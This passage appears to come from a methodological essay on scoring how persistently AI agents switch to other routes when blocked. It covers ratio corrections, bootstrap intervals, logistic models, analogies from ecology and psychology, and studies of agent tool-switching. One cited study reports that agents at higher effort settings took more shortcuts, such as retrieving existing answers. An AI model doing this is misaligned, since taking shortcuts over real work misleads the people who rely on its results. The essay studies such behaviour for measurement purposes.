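*Three Distributions in the Extended Occupancy Problem* (2022) studies the same extension. With p = 0.8, the random chooser reaches 4.07 routes with A's repertoire and 2.95 with B's. The maximum is also lower, since an agent that picked a new route every time would reach only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 of A's routes on average. The experimenter should estimate p from a log of faults. Attempts at routes the agent can't execute shouldn't count as faults, because the correction would then adjust for choices that the score is supposed to measure.

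### Counting blocks

If the number of attempts has no limit, the corrected score is useless, because a random chooser will eventually try everything. The plain ratio is still lower for an agent with more routes, even if it responds to each block in the same way as an agent with fewer. Suppose two agents, one with four routes and one with twelve, move to a new route after 80 percent of the blocks they run into and give up after the rest. The first will try 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95 routes on average, or 74 percent of its repertoire. The second will try 4.66, or 39 percent.

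The experimenter can measure that response directly:

share of blocks followed by a switch = switches to an untried available route / opportunities to switch

If the experimenter counts opportunities as in the trial record, A had five, because it had no attempts left after its sixth failure. B had three, because it had no untried routes left after its fourth. Both took every opportunity, so both score 1. If C stopped after three routes, it took two of its three opportunities and scores 0.67.

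Mouse experiments use a similar measure. In *Presynaptic Rac1 in the hippocampus selectively regulates working memory*, mice explored a maze with three arms for five minutes, and the researchers counted an alternation whenever a mouse entered all three arms in a row. They divided the alternations by the largest number the mouse could have made. A mouse that enters the arms in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 makes four overlapping runs of three entries, and three of those runs include every arm, so it scores 75 percent. The division keeps a mouse from scoring higher just because it moves more.

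The same researchers scored an eight-arm maze differently. They counted every return to an arm as an error and divided the errors by total entries. Once a mouse has visited all eight arms, any further entry counts as an error, so an energetic mouse could look forgetful. B's last two attempts would count against it in the same way, so the route score ignores blocks that come after the agent has tried everything.

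The score also needs a rule for retries. Suppose C tried the trash twice, the backup twice and the attachment twice. It eventually left two of the three blocked routes for a new one, so it still scores 0.67. A stricter version counts how often the next attempt after a blocked one uses a new route. C had five chances to do that and took two, so it scores 0.40. The first version measures whether an agent leaves a blocked route, and the second also measures how soon. Reporting both shows how much of a low score comes from retries.

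Dividing total switches by total opportunities across all trials is better than averaging the shares from separate trials, which gives too much weight to trials in which the agent gave up immediately. For agents that switch after 80 percent of blocks, the combined share is 0.80 regardless of the number of routes. The average of the separate shares is 0.68 with four routes and 0.60 with twelve, so averaging would again lower an agent's score for having more routes.

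### When an agent spreads its attempts unevenly

All these formulas count a route the agent tried once the same as one it tried fifty times, which is a problem in long trials with many choices. For example, an agent that tries one route 97 times and three others once each still has a T/K of 1.00.

The effective number of routes takes this into account. The ecologist Mark Hill described a family of such numbers in 1973 for measuring the diversity of species, and one of them is

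N = 1/(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²),

where q₁ is the share of attempts that went to the first route, and so on. If an agent spreads its attempts evenly over four routes, each share is 0.25 and N is 4. For the agent with 97 attempts by one route, N is 1.06. Dividing by K turns these into 1.00 and 0.27.

Hou and Tang use this measure for their puzzles, dividing it by the number of solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B normally gave answers equivalent to about 2.5 equally common solutions. When the researchers relabeled the values and shuffled the facts for each request, this effective number rose to about 4.6, while the share of valid answers fell only slightly, from 98.4 to 97.0 percent. The puzzles had the same solutions as before, so the effective number can rise without an increase in skill or drive.

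The effective number also depends on the number of attempts. A tried six routes once each, so its N is 6, the most that six attempts allow, but its share, N/K, is only 0.50. B's attempts split 2, 2, 1 and 1, so its N is 3.6 and its share is 0.90. That is also the highest share B could get, because six attempts can't divide evenly among four routes. N/K therefore has the same flaw as T/K when attempts are few. It works best with many attempts per route and is suitable only for comparing agents that made the same number of attempts.

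In blocked trials, the effective number also falls when an agent sensibly abandons routes that fail and keeps using whatever works. It is better suited to measuring how widely an agent spreads its choices across the routes it can execute when all of them are open and it can choose freely.

### What ecologists count as available

Ecologists have a similar problem when they ask whether an animal prefers a food or just comes across it often. The simplest measure, the forage ratio, is r/p, where r is a food's share of the diet and p is its share of the food in the environment. Ivlev's electivity index uses the same two numbers:

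E = (r − p)/(r + p)

E runs from −1, for a food the animal never eats, through 0, for one it eats in proportion to its abundance, toward 1. Suppose a fish is always twice as likely to eat a shrimp as any other item it meets. If shrimp make up 10 percent of the food, they will make up 18 percent of the diet, so the forage ratio is 1.8 and E is 0.29. If shrimp make up 60 percent of the food, they will make up 75 percent of the diet, so the forage ratio falls to 1.25 and E to 0.11, even though the fish's preference hasn't changed.

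Jacobs (1974), in *Quantitative Measurement of Food Selection*, called both measures useless for comparing foods that differ in abundance and proposed modified versions. His replacement for the forage ratio compares odds instead of shares:

Q = r(1 − p)/(p(1 − r))

For the fish, Q is 2 whether shrimp are rare or common, and Jacobs's modified electivity index, D = (r − p)/(r + p − 2rp), is 0.33 in both cases. T/K has the flaw Jacobs objected to, because it changes with the size of the repertoire even when the agent's behavior at each block stays the same. Counting switches per block is closer to his solution.

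Manly's alpha estimates how an animal would divide its choices if every food were equally plentiful, and it can allow for food running out. A manual on CRAN, the archive for the statistics language R, gives an example in which an animal has ten items of each of five foods and eats 9, 0, 0, 1 and 5 of them. If someone replaces each item as the animal eats it, alpha for the first food is 9/15 = 0.60. Without replacement, alpha rises to 0.74, because the animal kept finding the first food even after most of it had gone. Untried routes run out in the same way during a blocked trial, so a measure of switching has to account for how many are left.

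No single index has replaced the others. *Package {electivity}*, another software manual, lists seven for one dataset on caterpillars feeding on 19 kinds of tree.

All of them require the ecologist to decide what was available. *Movements, Home-Range Size and Habitat Selection of Mallards during Autumn Migration* uses Manly's selection ratio, which compares how much a duck uses a habitat with how much of it is available. A value near 1 means no preference. The study counted everything inside the area each duck ranged over as available, on the grounds that a duck can go almost anywhere. But the duck's own movements determine that area. If it dislikes a marsh and never goes near it, the marsh falls outside the area and doesn't count as avoided. Taking an agent's repertoire from its free trials would create the same circularity.

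Ecologists have known since at least 1980 that this decision, which is often somewhat arbitrary, can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a fish lives among snails, worms and shrimp.

| Food | Share of available food | Share of diet | Forage ratio | Forage ratio without snails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snails | 60% | 5% | 0.08 | – |
| Worms | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Shrimp | 10% | 55% | 5.50 | 2.32 |

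With snails on the list, the fish seems to prefer worms. If an ecologist decides that snails are too hard for this fish to eat and leaves them out, worms make up 75 percent of the available food and 42 percent of the diet, and the fish seems to avoid them. One remedy is to rank the foods by use and by availability and compare the ranks. On the full list, shrimp rank first in use and third in availability, while worms rank second in both. Without snails, shrimp rank first in use and second in availability, while worms rank second in use and first in availability. By this measure, shrimp are preferred to worms by two ranks on both lists, so including snails doesn't affect that comparison.

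A doubtful route can distort the corrected score even more. C never tried to restore the file from an earlier version. If an experimenter decides that C can't execute that route, K falls to 3, R to 2.74 and the maximum to 3. C's corrected score then rises from −0.40 to 1.00.

### Carrying doubt about K into the result

A decision about one route can matter this much, so an interval that treats K as known will be too narrow. The probes sample what the agent can do, just as the free trials sample what it tries.

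The bootstrap can account for both. The experimenter imitates a new study by drawing at random from the results of the old one, putting each result back before the next draw. It takes these steps:

1. For each route, draw as many probe results as there were originally, and see whether the route still passes. The routes that pass form a new repertoire.
2. Draw as many free trials as there were originally.
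3. Count T again in those trials, leaving out attempts by routes that are no longer in the repertoire.
4. Calculate the score with the new T and K.
5. Repeat all this about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

Suppose C goes through 20 free trials. It tries all four routes in 12 of them and leaves out the earlier version in the other eight. T averages 3.6, so the corrected score is 0.44. Resampling only the trials gives an interval from 0.16 to 0.72. Suppose also that C passed the probe for the earlier version on 16 of 20 tries, the lowest passing result, and passed the other three probes every time. When the experimenter resamples the probes too, the earlier version passes in 63 percent of the samples and fails in 37 percent. In the samples where it fails, only the other three routes count, and C scores 1.00 because it tried all three in every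 trial. The interval now runs from 0.16 to 1.00, so it no longer rules out that C tries every route it can execute.

The bootstrap doesn't account for the uncertainty in a perfect record. If an agent succeeded on all five tries at a route, every bootstrap sample will also contain five successes. Yet if all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) that the true rate is below 0.8. The experimenter can allow for this by drawing a plausible success rate for each route, given its results, and counting the route when that rate exceeds the threshold. Neither method accounts for routes missing from the list, so the interval's reliability also depends on how thoroughly the experimenter searched for routes.

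Trials on the same task often share peculiarities, such as a confusing error message, so resampling them one by one would make the result look more certain than it is. Hou and Tang instead resampled whole groups of related puzzles 2,000 times. They warn that three groups would be too few for this method. Sixty trials on three tasks therefore provide less information than the number of trials suggests, and adding tasks will help more than adding trials to each task.

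To compare two agents, the experimenter should resample the results of both, calculate the difference between their scores each time, and report an interval for the difference. If the agents faced the same tasks, each round should use the same sample of tasks for both, so that an unusually hard task doesn't count against only one of them.

### Which form to use

| Design | Form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
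| Enough attempts for every route, and agents with similar repertoires | T/K, or (T − 1)/(K − 1) to count only switches | Coarse when K is small |
| As many attempts as each agent has routes | T/K | Longer trials for broader agents |
| The same fixed number of attempts for agents with different repertoires | (T − R)/(min(K, b) − R) | Unstable when K and b are far apart |
| Routes blocked one after another, with no fixed number of attempts | Switches divided by opportunities | Needs a rule for retries |
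| Many free choices with every route open | Effective number of routes, divided by K | Depends on the number of attempts |
| One or more routes close to the pass mark | Any of these, with and without the doubtful routes | May leave the comparison undecided |

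## When dividing by breadth misleads

Dividing the number of routes tried by K removes the influence of breadth only if the two rise in proportion, so that an agent with twice as many routes tries twice as many. Suppose instead that equally persistent agents try a + cK routes on average. Their ratio is then

T/K = c + a/K

and the last part shrinks as K grows. If a is above zero, an agent with more routes scores lower than an equally persistent agent with fewer.

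This happens to the agents described earlier that switch after 80 percent of blocks. They try an average of 2.95 routes when they have four and 4.66 when they have twelve. A straight line through those two points rises by 0.21 for each extra route in the repertoire, but it starts at 2.1 instead of zero. Dividing by the number of available routes makes that 2.1 add 0.52 to the score of an agent with four routes and 0.17 to the score of an agent with twelve.

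Physiologists once made the same mistake with the heart. To judge whether a man's heart pumped a normal amount of blood per beat, they divided the amount by his weight or by the surface area of his body. Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, measured 50 healthy young men and fitted a line to the results:

blood per beat (ml) = 0.32 × weight (kg) + 79.5

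The average man weighed 70.3 kg and pumped 102 ml, or 1.45 ml per kilogram. At that rate, a man of 90 kg should pump 131 ml, but the line gives 108 ml. Dividing by weight would therefore make a heavy man with a healthy heart seem well below normal, and a light man seem above it. Tanner wanted doctors to compare each patient with the line instead, and he argued the general case against such ratios in a companion paper, *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards*. More than forty years later, Kronmal (1993) complained in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* that researchers had largely ignored these warnings, and recommended that they avoid ratios in regression altogether.

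It is hard to check whether a ratio is safe. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data*, invented ten pairs of numbers with no correlation between numerator and denominator. The intercept of the line fitted to them was not significantly different from zero, so a researcher who ran the usual test might have gone ahead and divided. But dividing created a dependence on the denominator, with a correlation of −0.68 between it and the resulting ratio.

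One repair is to subtract the starting value a and use (T − a)/K. With a = 2.1, both of the agents above score 0.21. But this works only if T rises in a straight line with K, and here it doesn't. An agent with eight routes and the same habit of switching tries 4.16 on average and would score 0.26, so it would look more persistent than the other two.

### Two ratios with the same denominator

The score may agree with another measure of persistence only because both are divided by K, the number of routes the agent can execute. For example, an experimenter who tries to validate the score by comparing it with minutes worked divided by K could mistake the effect of the shared denominator for evidence that both measure drive.

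Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897. If T, K and the minutes M are unrelated to one another, the correlation between T/K and M/K is approximately

v_K² / √((v_T² + v_K²)(v_M² + v_K²))

where each v is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean. When all three are equal, the correlation is 0.5. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates the result with measurements of three bones, grouped in threes completely at random. Dividing two of the bones by the third still produces correlated ratios. Brett (2004) quotes Pearson's remark that part of one published correlation was "solely due to his arithmetic".

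The table shows eight invented agents, one for each combination of two repertoire sizes, two numbers of routes tried and two working times.

| Routes in repertoire | Routes tried | Minutes spent | Routes tried / K | Minutes / K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 20 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 40 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
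| 12 | 4 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 40 | 0.33 | 3.3 |

The number of routes an agent tried doesn't help predict how long it worked, so those two columns have a correlation of zero. The last two columns have a correlation of 0.64.

Allison and colleagues give an example from nutrition, also with invented figures. People who eat more in total tend to eat both more fat and more sugar. After a regression-based adjustment for total calories, fat and sugar have a correlation of 0.00. If a researcher instead correlates the percentage of calories from fat with the percentage from sugar, the answer is 0.86 by their calculation. (The means and standard deviations they list give about 0.7 in Pearson's formula, which would still be badly misleading.)

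Ratios are sometimes the right choice. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* describes the opposite error: if the causes act on the ratios, multiplying them by a shared denominator produces a spurious correlation between the totals. An agent that tries half of the routes it can execute has a stable share, so T/K describes it well. An agent that gives up after three failures, however many routes remain, has a stable count, and dividing that count by K makes it seem to try less each time it learns a new route. An experimenter can test which description fits better by closing some routes in advance and checking whether the agent's count or share stays the same.

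### The same dispute in creativity research

Psychologists who study creativity have argued about a similar correction for decades. In a common test, people list as many uses as they can for an object such as a brick. Fluency is the number of ideas they list, and flexibility is the number of categories those ideas fall into. Building a wall and building a shed belong to one category, and using the brick as a doorstop belongs to another. Someone who lists more ideas will usually cover more categories, even without a special talent for switching between them.

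Suppose three people draw their ideas at random from the same ten equally common categories and differ only in how many ideas they give. The occupancy formula gives the average number of categories each would cover, and the other columns show how three corrections change the scores.

| Ideas given | Categories covered | Categories per idea | Categories in first five ideas | Distance from a fitted straight line |
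|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.82 | 4.10 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.65 | 4.10 | +0.55 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0.44 | 4.10 | −0.18 |

All three are equally flexible by design. Dividing reverses the original bias, so the person with the fewest ideas now looks the most flexible. Regression removes the overall trend, but it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, so the person in the middle scores too high. Counting only the first five ideas treats everyone alike, but it discards most of the longest list, and people often reach their more unusual ideas late. Paul Silvia and colleagues (2008) had people choose their two best ideas and asked judges to rate those, which also equalizes the number of responses without favoring the early ones.

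A correction can also leave little to measure. In 1979, the psychologist Dennis Hocevar statistically removed the influence of fluency from originality scores and found that the remaining differences between people were unreliable. One reading is that the uncorrected scores had mostly measured fluency. But some researchers consider producing many ideas part of creativity, and in their view the correction had removed some of the creativity.

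Route scores can lose reliability in the same way. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't measurement error. If T and K each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.7, a formula that Allison and colleagues discuss gives a reliability of only 0.56 for the part of T that K doesn't predict. A ratio is about equally unreliable when it is a legitimate correction.

### Modeling each opportunity to switch

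The alternative is to stop summarizing each agent with a single fraction and analyze every opportunity to switch separately. A logistic regression does this by predicting the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance that the agent switches divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + aᵢ + βs − γc − δn

The terms are as follows.

- p is the chance that agent i responds to a block by trying an available route it hasn't yet tried in that trial.
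- μ is the log-odds for an average agent when s, c and n are all zero.
- aᵢ is the agent term, which is positive for an agent that switches more readily than average under the same conditions.
- s is the agent's probed success rate on the most promising route it has left.
- c is the cost of that route, measured as the time it took in the probes divided by the time remaining.
- n is the opportunity's place in the sequence, measured as the number of earlier blocks the agent has met in that trial.
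- β, γ and δ are weights, estimated from the data, for how much success rate, cost and place in the sequence matter.

The experimenter must decide in advance how to identify the most promising route, for example as the one with the most successes per minute in the probes. An agent that stops doesn't reveal which route it would have tried next, so s and c must come from the same rule whether or not the agent switches.

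The bias against breadth returns if the experimenter gives every untried route its own row in the data and predicts whether the agent tries it next. If two agents both switch 80 percent of the time and choose at random among their untried routes, an agent with three left has a 27 percent chance of trying any given route next, and an agent with eleven left has a 7 percent chance. The broader agent would seem reluctant to try any of them. The experimenter can study which route an agent chooses in a separate analysis of the opportunities where it did switch.

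To see how the agent term works, suppose μ is 0.5, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, and three people have just met their first block, so n is 0.

| | Locksmith | Handyman | Half-hearted locksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent term | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Success rate on best remaining route | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost as share of remaining time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds of switching | 1.925 | 1.125 | 0.925 |
| Chance of switching | 87% | 75% | 72% |

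The handyman and the half-hearted locksmith switch almost equally often, but the handyman has worse routes to switch to, while the half-hearted locksmith has good ones and still holds back. Her agent term is lower as a result. It is one unit below the other locksmith's, which means that under identical conditions her odds of switching are lower by a factor of about 2.7.

The differences between agent terms are therefore the residual, the part that skill doesn't explain. K doesn't appear in the equation because an agent that runs out of routes adds no more rows. To check that breadth no longer matters, the experimenter can add the number of untried routes as another predictor. If its weight is clearly different from zero, the model leaves out some effect of having more options.

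The analysis has to include each opportunity's place in the sequence because broad agents reach later opportunities than narrow ones. Suppose every agent becomes less willing to switch after each failure. An agent with twelve routes may meet eleven opportunities in a trial, most of them late, while an agent with four routes meets at most three. Without a term for place in the sequence, the broad agent would look less persistent only because the experimenter had watched it for longer.

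Agents A and B cause a different problem because both took every opportunity they had. A higher agent term always fits a perfect record slightly better, so no finite value fits best. The usual solution is to assume that agent terms follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average. The pull is stronger for agents with less data, so if the routes were similar, B, with three opportunities, would end up closer to the average than A, with five.

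The probes also measure success rates with error. A route that truly works 80 percent of the time will often score from 70 to 90 percent in twenty tries. These errors make β too small, so some of the influence of skill ends up in the agent term. The experimenter can reduce the problem by fitting the probe results and the free trials in one model that treats the true success rates as unknown.

### Why people stick to one strategy

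Someone may keep using one strategy because it works better for them than the alternatives, even though this can look like rigidity. Weis and Kunde (2023), in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, tested this in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. They could rotate one shape mentally or hold down a key to rotate it on the screen. In a group of earlier experiments with similar choices, 54 percent of people had used one strategy in more than 90 percent of trials.

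Weis and Kunde first had each person use each strategy in separate blocks of trials, then adjusted the on-screen rotation to match that person's mental rotation. The shape on the screen turned slowly for people who rotated shapes slowly in their mind, and the rotated image sometimes failed to load for those who made more mistakes mentally. Participants could then choose freely between the strategies.

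In the first experiment, the adjustment equalized accuracy, but mental rotation remained about half a second slower. Of the 54 participants, 22 used one strategy in at least 90 percent of trials, and 17 of those 22 preferred the key. A person who was one second slower at mental rotation was expected to use the key about 22 percentage points more often.

In the second experiment, Weis and Kunde added a 511-millisecond delay before the shape began to turn. The remaining difference in speed was small and not statistically significant. Seven participants now strongly preferred one strategy and seven the other, and differences in speed no longer predicted how often people used the key. Much of the apparent unwillingness to switch had come from differences in how well the strategies worked.

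Weis and Kunde's two experiments support the cost term most directly, since time changed between them. Accuracy was about equal in both, so they can't show how much unequal accuracy would have mattered. Siegler and Lemaire's work on multiplication gives better support for including success rates, because differences in both speed and accuracy best predicted people's choices. The comparison between Weis and Kunde's experiments is also fairly weak statistically (p = 0.048, one-sided), and neither experiment included a group without calibration.

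Among the 14 people who still strongly preferred one strategy, choices correlated more closely with which strategy they thought was faster (0.67) than with which one was actually faster. Weis and Kunde asked for these opinions after the choices, so people may have been justifying what they had done. But an agent that wrongly believes a route won't work may not try it, and in a model that contains only measured success rates, that mistake will look like a lack of persistence. The experimenter can ask the agent after the trials how likely it thinks each route is to work, and check whether replacing s with those estimates changes the agent terms.

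### Why a second regression gives the wrong answer

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether AI agents with more training on long tasks switch more. A two-step analysis will underestimate the effect of training if training and breadth are correlated. In this analysis, the experimenter predicts T from K, subtracts the predicted T from each agent's actual T, and checks whether the differences rise with training.

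The reason is that the first step gives breadth the credit for everything it can predict, including some of what training did. Measure K and training D on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Suppose the true relationship is

T = bK + dD + error

apart from a constant. A regression on K alone finds a slope of b + dr, because agents with larger repertoires also tend to have more training. The differences left over are dD − drK plus error. When the experimenter regresses these on D, the slope is d − dr², or

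d(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.6, the second step recovers only 64 percent of the true effect, and with a correlation of 0.8 it recovers 36 percent. More data won't help, because the shortfall doesn't depend on the sample size.

The ecologist Robert Freckleton criticized this practice in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* (2002), and Allison and colleagues also note that it isn't always equivalent to the full regression. The remedy is to put K and D into one regression, which separates their effects correctly if the model is right. Likewise, the experimenter should include training as a term in the opportunity model. Estimating the agent terms first and then comparing them with training would repeat the error, and the pull of those estimates toward the average would shrink the effect further.

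### Measuring propensities alongside capabilities

Some AI researchers have begun to model what a system tends to do with the same mathematics that they use for what it can do. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success rises with the system's ability θ and falls with the difficulty b of the question:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts.

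Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities need a different curve, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. They ask the reader to choose between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Each question therefore has a band of suitable propensities, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

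P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and adjusting the steepness keeps the chance of success close to one half at each limit. If there's no upper limit, the formula reduces to the capability formula.

They tested the model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers would reflect propensity more than inability. Twelve language models answered them without special instructions, and again under seven prompts that asked for tendencies ranging from strong in one direction to strong in the other. The measured propensities usually followed the prompts closely, with correlations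 of 0.9 or more in most cases. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose measured introversion hardly followed the prompts (0.12).

Information about propensities slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding propensities raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on. There was no significant gain when it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks.

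*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions written by a language model. A second language model judged which band of propensities each question called for. Both limits of the band matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions, and both were within one level on a seven-level scale for 83.2 percent. This checks the questions but does not yet measure any AI system's propensities. The 28 propensities don't include persistence after failure, though conscientiousness and the need for achievement are fairly close to it.

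Both papers leave multi-step agents for future work, so nobody has yet tested these curves on switching between routes. The opportunity model can use the ordinary S-shaped curve because it predicts whether the agent tries another route, and more persistence should always make that more likely. Predicting whether the agent does well would require a band, because an agent with too little persistence gives up while a good route remains, and one with too much spends hours on an obstacle that someone could have removed with a phone call.

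### When drive produces breadth

All these corrections try to remove the effect of breadth, but an agent may have many routes because it is driven. A locksmith who can't bear to leave a lock unopened will practice more and learn more methods than a colleague who does the job for the wages. An analyst who adjusts for the number of methods each knows therefore removes part of the effect of the first locksmith's drive.

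Suppose each unit of drive leads a locksmith to learn two extra routes, and each extra route she knows adds 0.5 to the number she tries when blocked. Drive also adds 0.5 directly, even among locksmiths who know the same number of routes. One unit of drive then adds 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the number of routes she tries. An analyst who compares only locksmiths of equal breadth will find an effect of 0.5, a third of the total.

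Training could produce both breadth and persistence in an AI system without either causing the other. A system rewarded for finishing long tasks may learn many ways round obstacles and also learn to keep going after a failure. We would expect this if Soares is right that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. Biologists face a similar problem when they disable a gene in an animal. *The fallacy of ratio correction to address confounding factors* (2012) points out that this often changes body weight, along with lean mass and other traits. Dividing by weight can't separate the differences that came from the gene from those that came from the change in size.

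The opportunity model avoids part of this problem because each agent has both strong and weak routes. If a locksmith switches more readily when her best remaining route is a strong one, her general level of drive can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. The analyst can estimate β from such comparisons alone by giving each agent its own unrestricted term, without assuming that these terms follow a bell curve. The estimated effect of skill then doesn't include the effect of drive that happens to accompany it. This method requires many opportunities per agent, and the perfect records of A and B become a problem again.

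Dividing by breadth still counts a locksmith's better routes as skill, even if she learned them because she was driven. With AI agents, an experimenter could vary breadth directly by copying one agent and removing a random selection of tools from each copy. The copies would differ in breadth but not in training, so the results would show how much extra routes alone add to the count of routes tried. Testing saved versions from different stages of training could help show whether persistence broadens the repertoire, since it would reveal which appears first. But something else in the training might cause both.

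A defender of the adjusted score can accept all this and reply that the score measures something narrower, which is how readily an agent moves on to another of its current routes when one fails. The driven locksmith and a colleague who learned the same methods at a compulsory course may get the same adjusted score, and for this purpose that is correct. But the score doesn't measure how much drive went into acquiring the routes, or how many routes a blocked agent is likely to try in total, which someone guarding a building needs to know. A burglar who tries eight ways in is more of a problem than one who tries three, even if the first knows twenty ways and the second knows only three.

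The experimenter can report an adjusted score alone when breadth was assigned at random, because drive can't then have produced the difference in breadth. In most other comparisons, the experimenter should report both adjusted and unadjusted scores, particularly when the agents had different training or chose for themselves what to learn. The experimenter should also report T and K separately, because a higher ratio can come from trying more routes or from being able to execute fewer, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone. If one agent tries more routes in total but has a lower agent term, the experimenter can say that it tries more and makes less use of what it can do, but not that either agent is simply more driven.

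## What the residual can show about motivation

After the adjustment for skill, the half-hearted locksmith still had a lower agent term than her colleague. The example stipulated that she was half-hearted, but with a real agent, the experimenter has to work out what produced the residual. Weak pursuit of the outcome is one possible cause. The table lists six others, each with a change to the experiment that would help to identify it.

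| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A trained habit of retrying | Make the outcome worthless | The agent keeps trying as before |
| A default search order | Reverse the order in which the agent meets the routes | Different routes go untried |
| Caution toward unfamiliar routes | Let the agent practice the neglected routes first | It starts to try them |
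| A learned stopping rule | Vary the time allowed and the usefulness of the outcome | It stops after the same number of failures every time |
| Compliance with limits | Say that the neglected routes are allowed | It starts to try them |
| Errors in the probes | Repeat the probes under the conditions of the free trials | The repertoire changes and the residual shrinks |

Caution and compliance produce the same result in the table, so the experimenter should vary permission and practice separately. If a locksmith starts drilling as soon as the landlord says she may, she was holding back because of the lease. If she starts only after an afternoon of practice on scrap locks, she was probably wary of the drill.

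A habit can push the residual in either direction. An agent that has learned to repeat a failed step will switch less than its skills allow, and one that has learned to do something different after every error message will switch more. Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to separate habits from goal-directed actions. They train a person or an animal to do something for a reward, then make the reward worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with an AI agent. The experimenter can cut the reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

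Stopping rules can also come from training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which works against any task that rewards extra effort. Many models now also have an effort setting that lets users control how much computation the model uses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort made agents check their own work more and take more shortcuts, such as retrieving an existing answer. The same model can therefore have a different residual at each setting.

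Probes can mislead if they differ too much from the free trials. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents know when a reusable tool is worth building. All four models it reports on, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly the best possible choices when the problem was an abstract exercise in text, but none did when they had to write the tools as scripts. An experimenter who ran the probes in text and the free trials in code would wrongly conclude that these agents could have used the skill in code and chose not to.

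### Routines that outlast their usefulness

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and some keep using the old rule. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the test for AI agents that use software tools. In the main experiment, the agent arranges meetings over 90 turns and can look up free times with three groups of five tools. All fifteen tools do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the agent finds out only because its calls start to fail. In control runs, the later changes don't happen.

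Ye looked at the turns in which an agent left out the working group entirely. In at least 96 percent of these turns, the agent went mainly to a group that had worked earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely left out the working group, but when it did, it nearly always returned to the one that had just stopped working. The other four models went back to a group that had worked even earlier about half the time or more.

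Part of this pattern comes from the design. When the third group works, both other groups have worked before, so any wrong choice counts as a return to an old routine. Stronger evidence comes from runs in which the agent had clearly settled on the second group before the third replaced it. In those runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went back to the second group in 100 percent of the turns where it left out the working group, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 93 percent.

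A short instruction to keep using whichever tool had just worked, and to change groups as soon as it failed, removed much of the problem for some models. Ye scores an agent by multiplying together the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change, so shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.40. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini improved only slightly. The instruction added no tools and didn't make the meetings more important, so the low scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek came largely from how they chose tools and shouldn't be read as a lack of drive.

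GPT-5.5's low score wasn't much of a failure, because it usually called the working group along with the others and completed the task in 87 percent of turns after its first change to the third group. Counting routes would make it look persistent, but it may only have been hedging.

Hidden blocks don't fully explain these routines either. In a small follow-up, the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek hardly changed when failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable.

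### Mistaken beliefs

A mistaken belief can look like a lack of persistence. Arghal and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that navigated their grids. They trained small classifiers to decode what the model represented in each square from its internal activity, then calculated the best moves on the resulting rough map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4 percent in mazes to 88.4 percent in grids with few walls.

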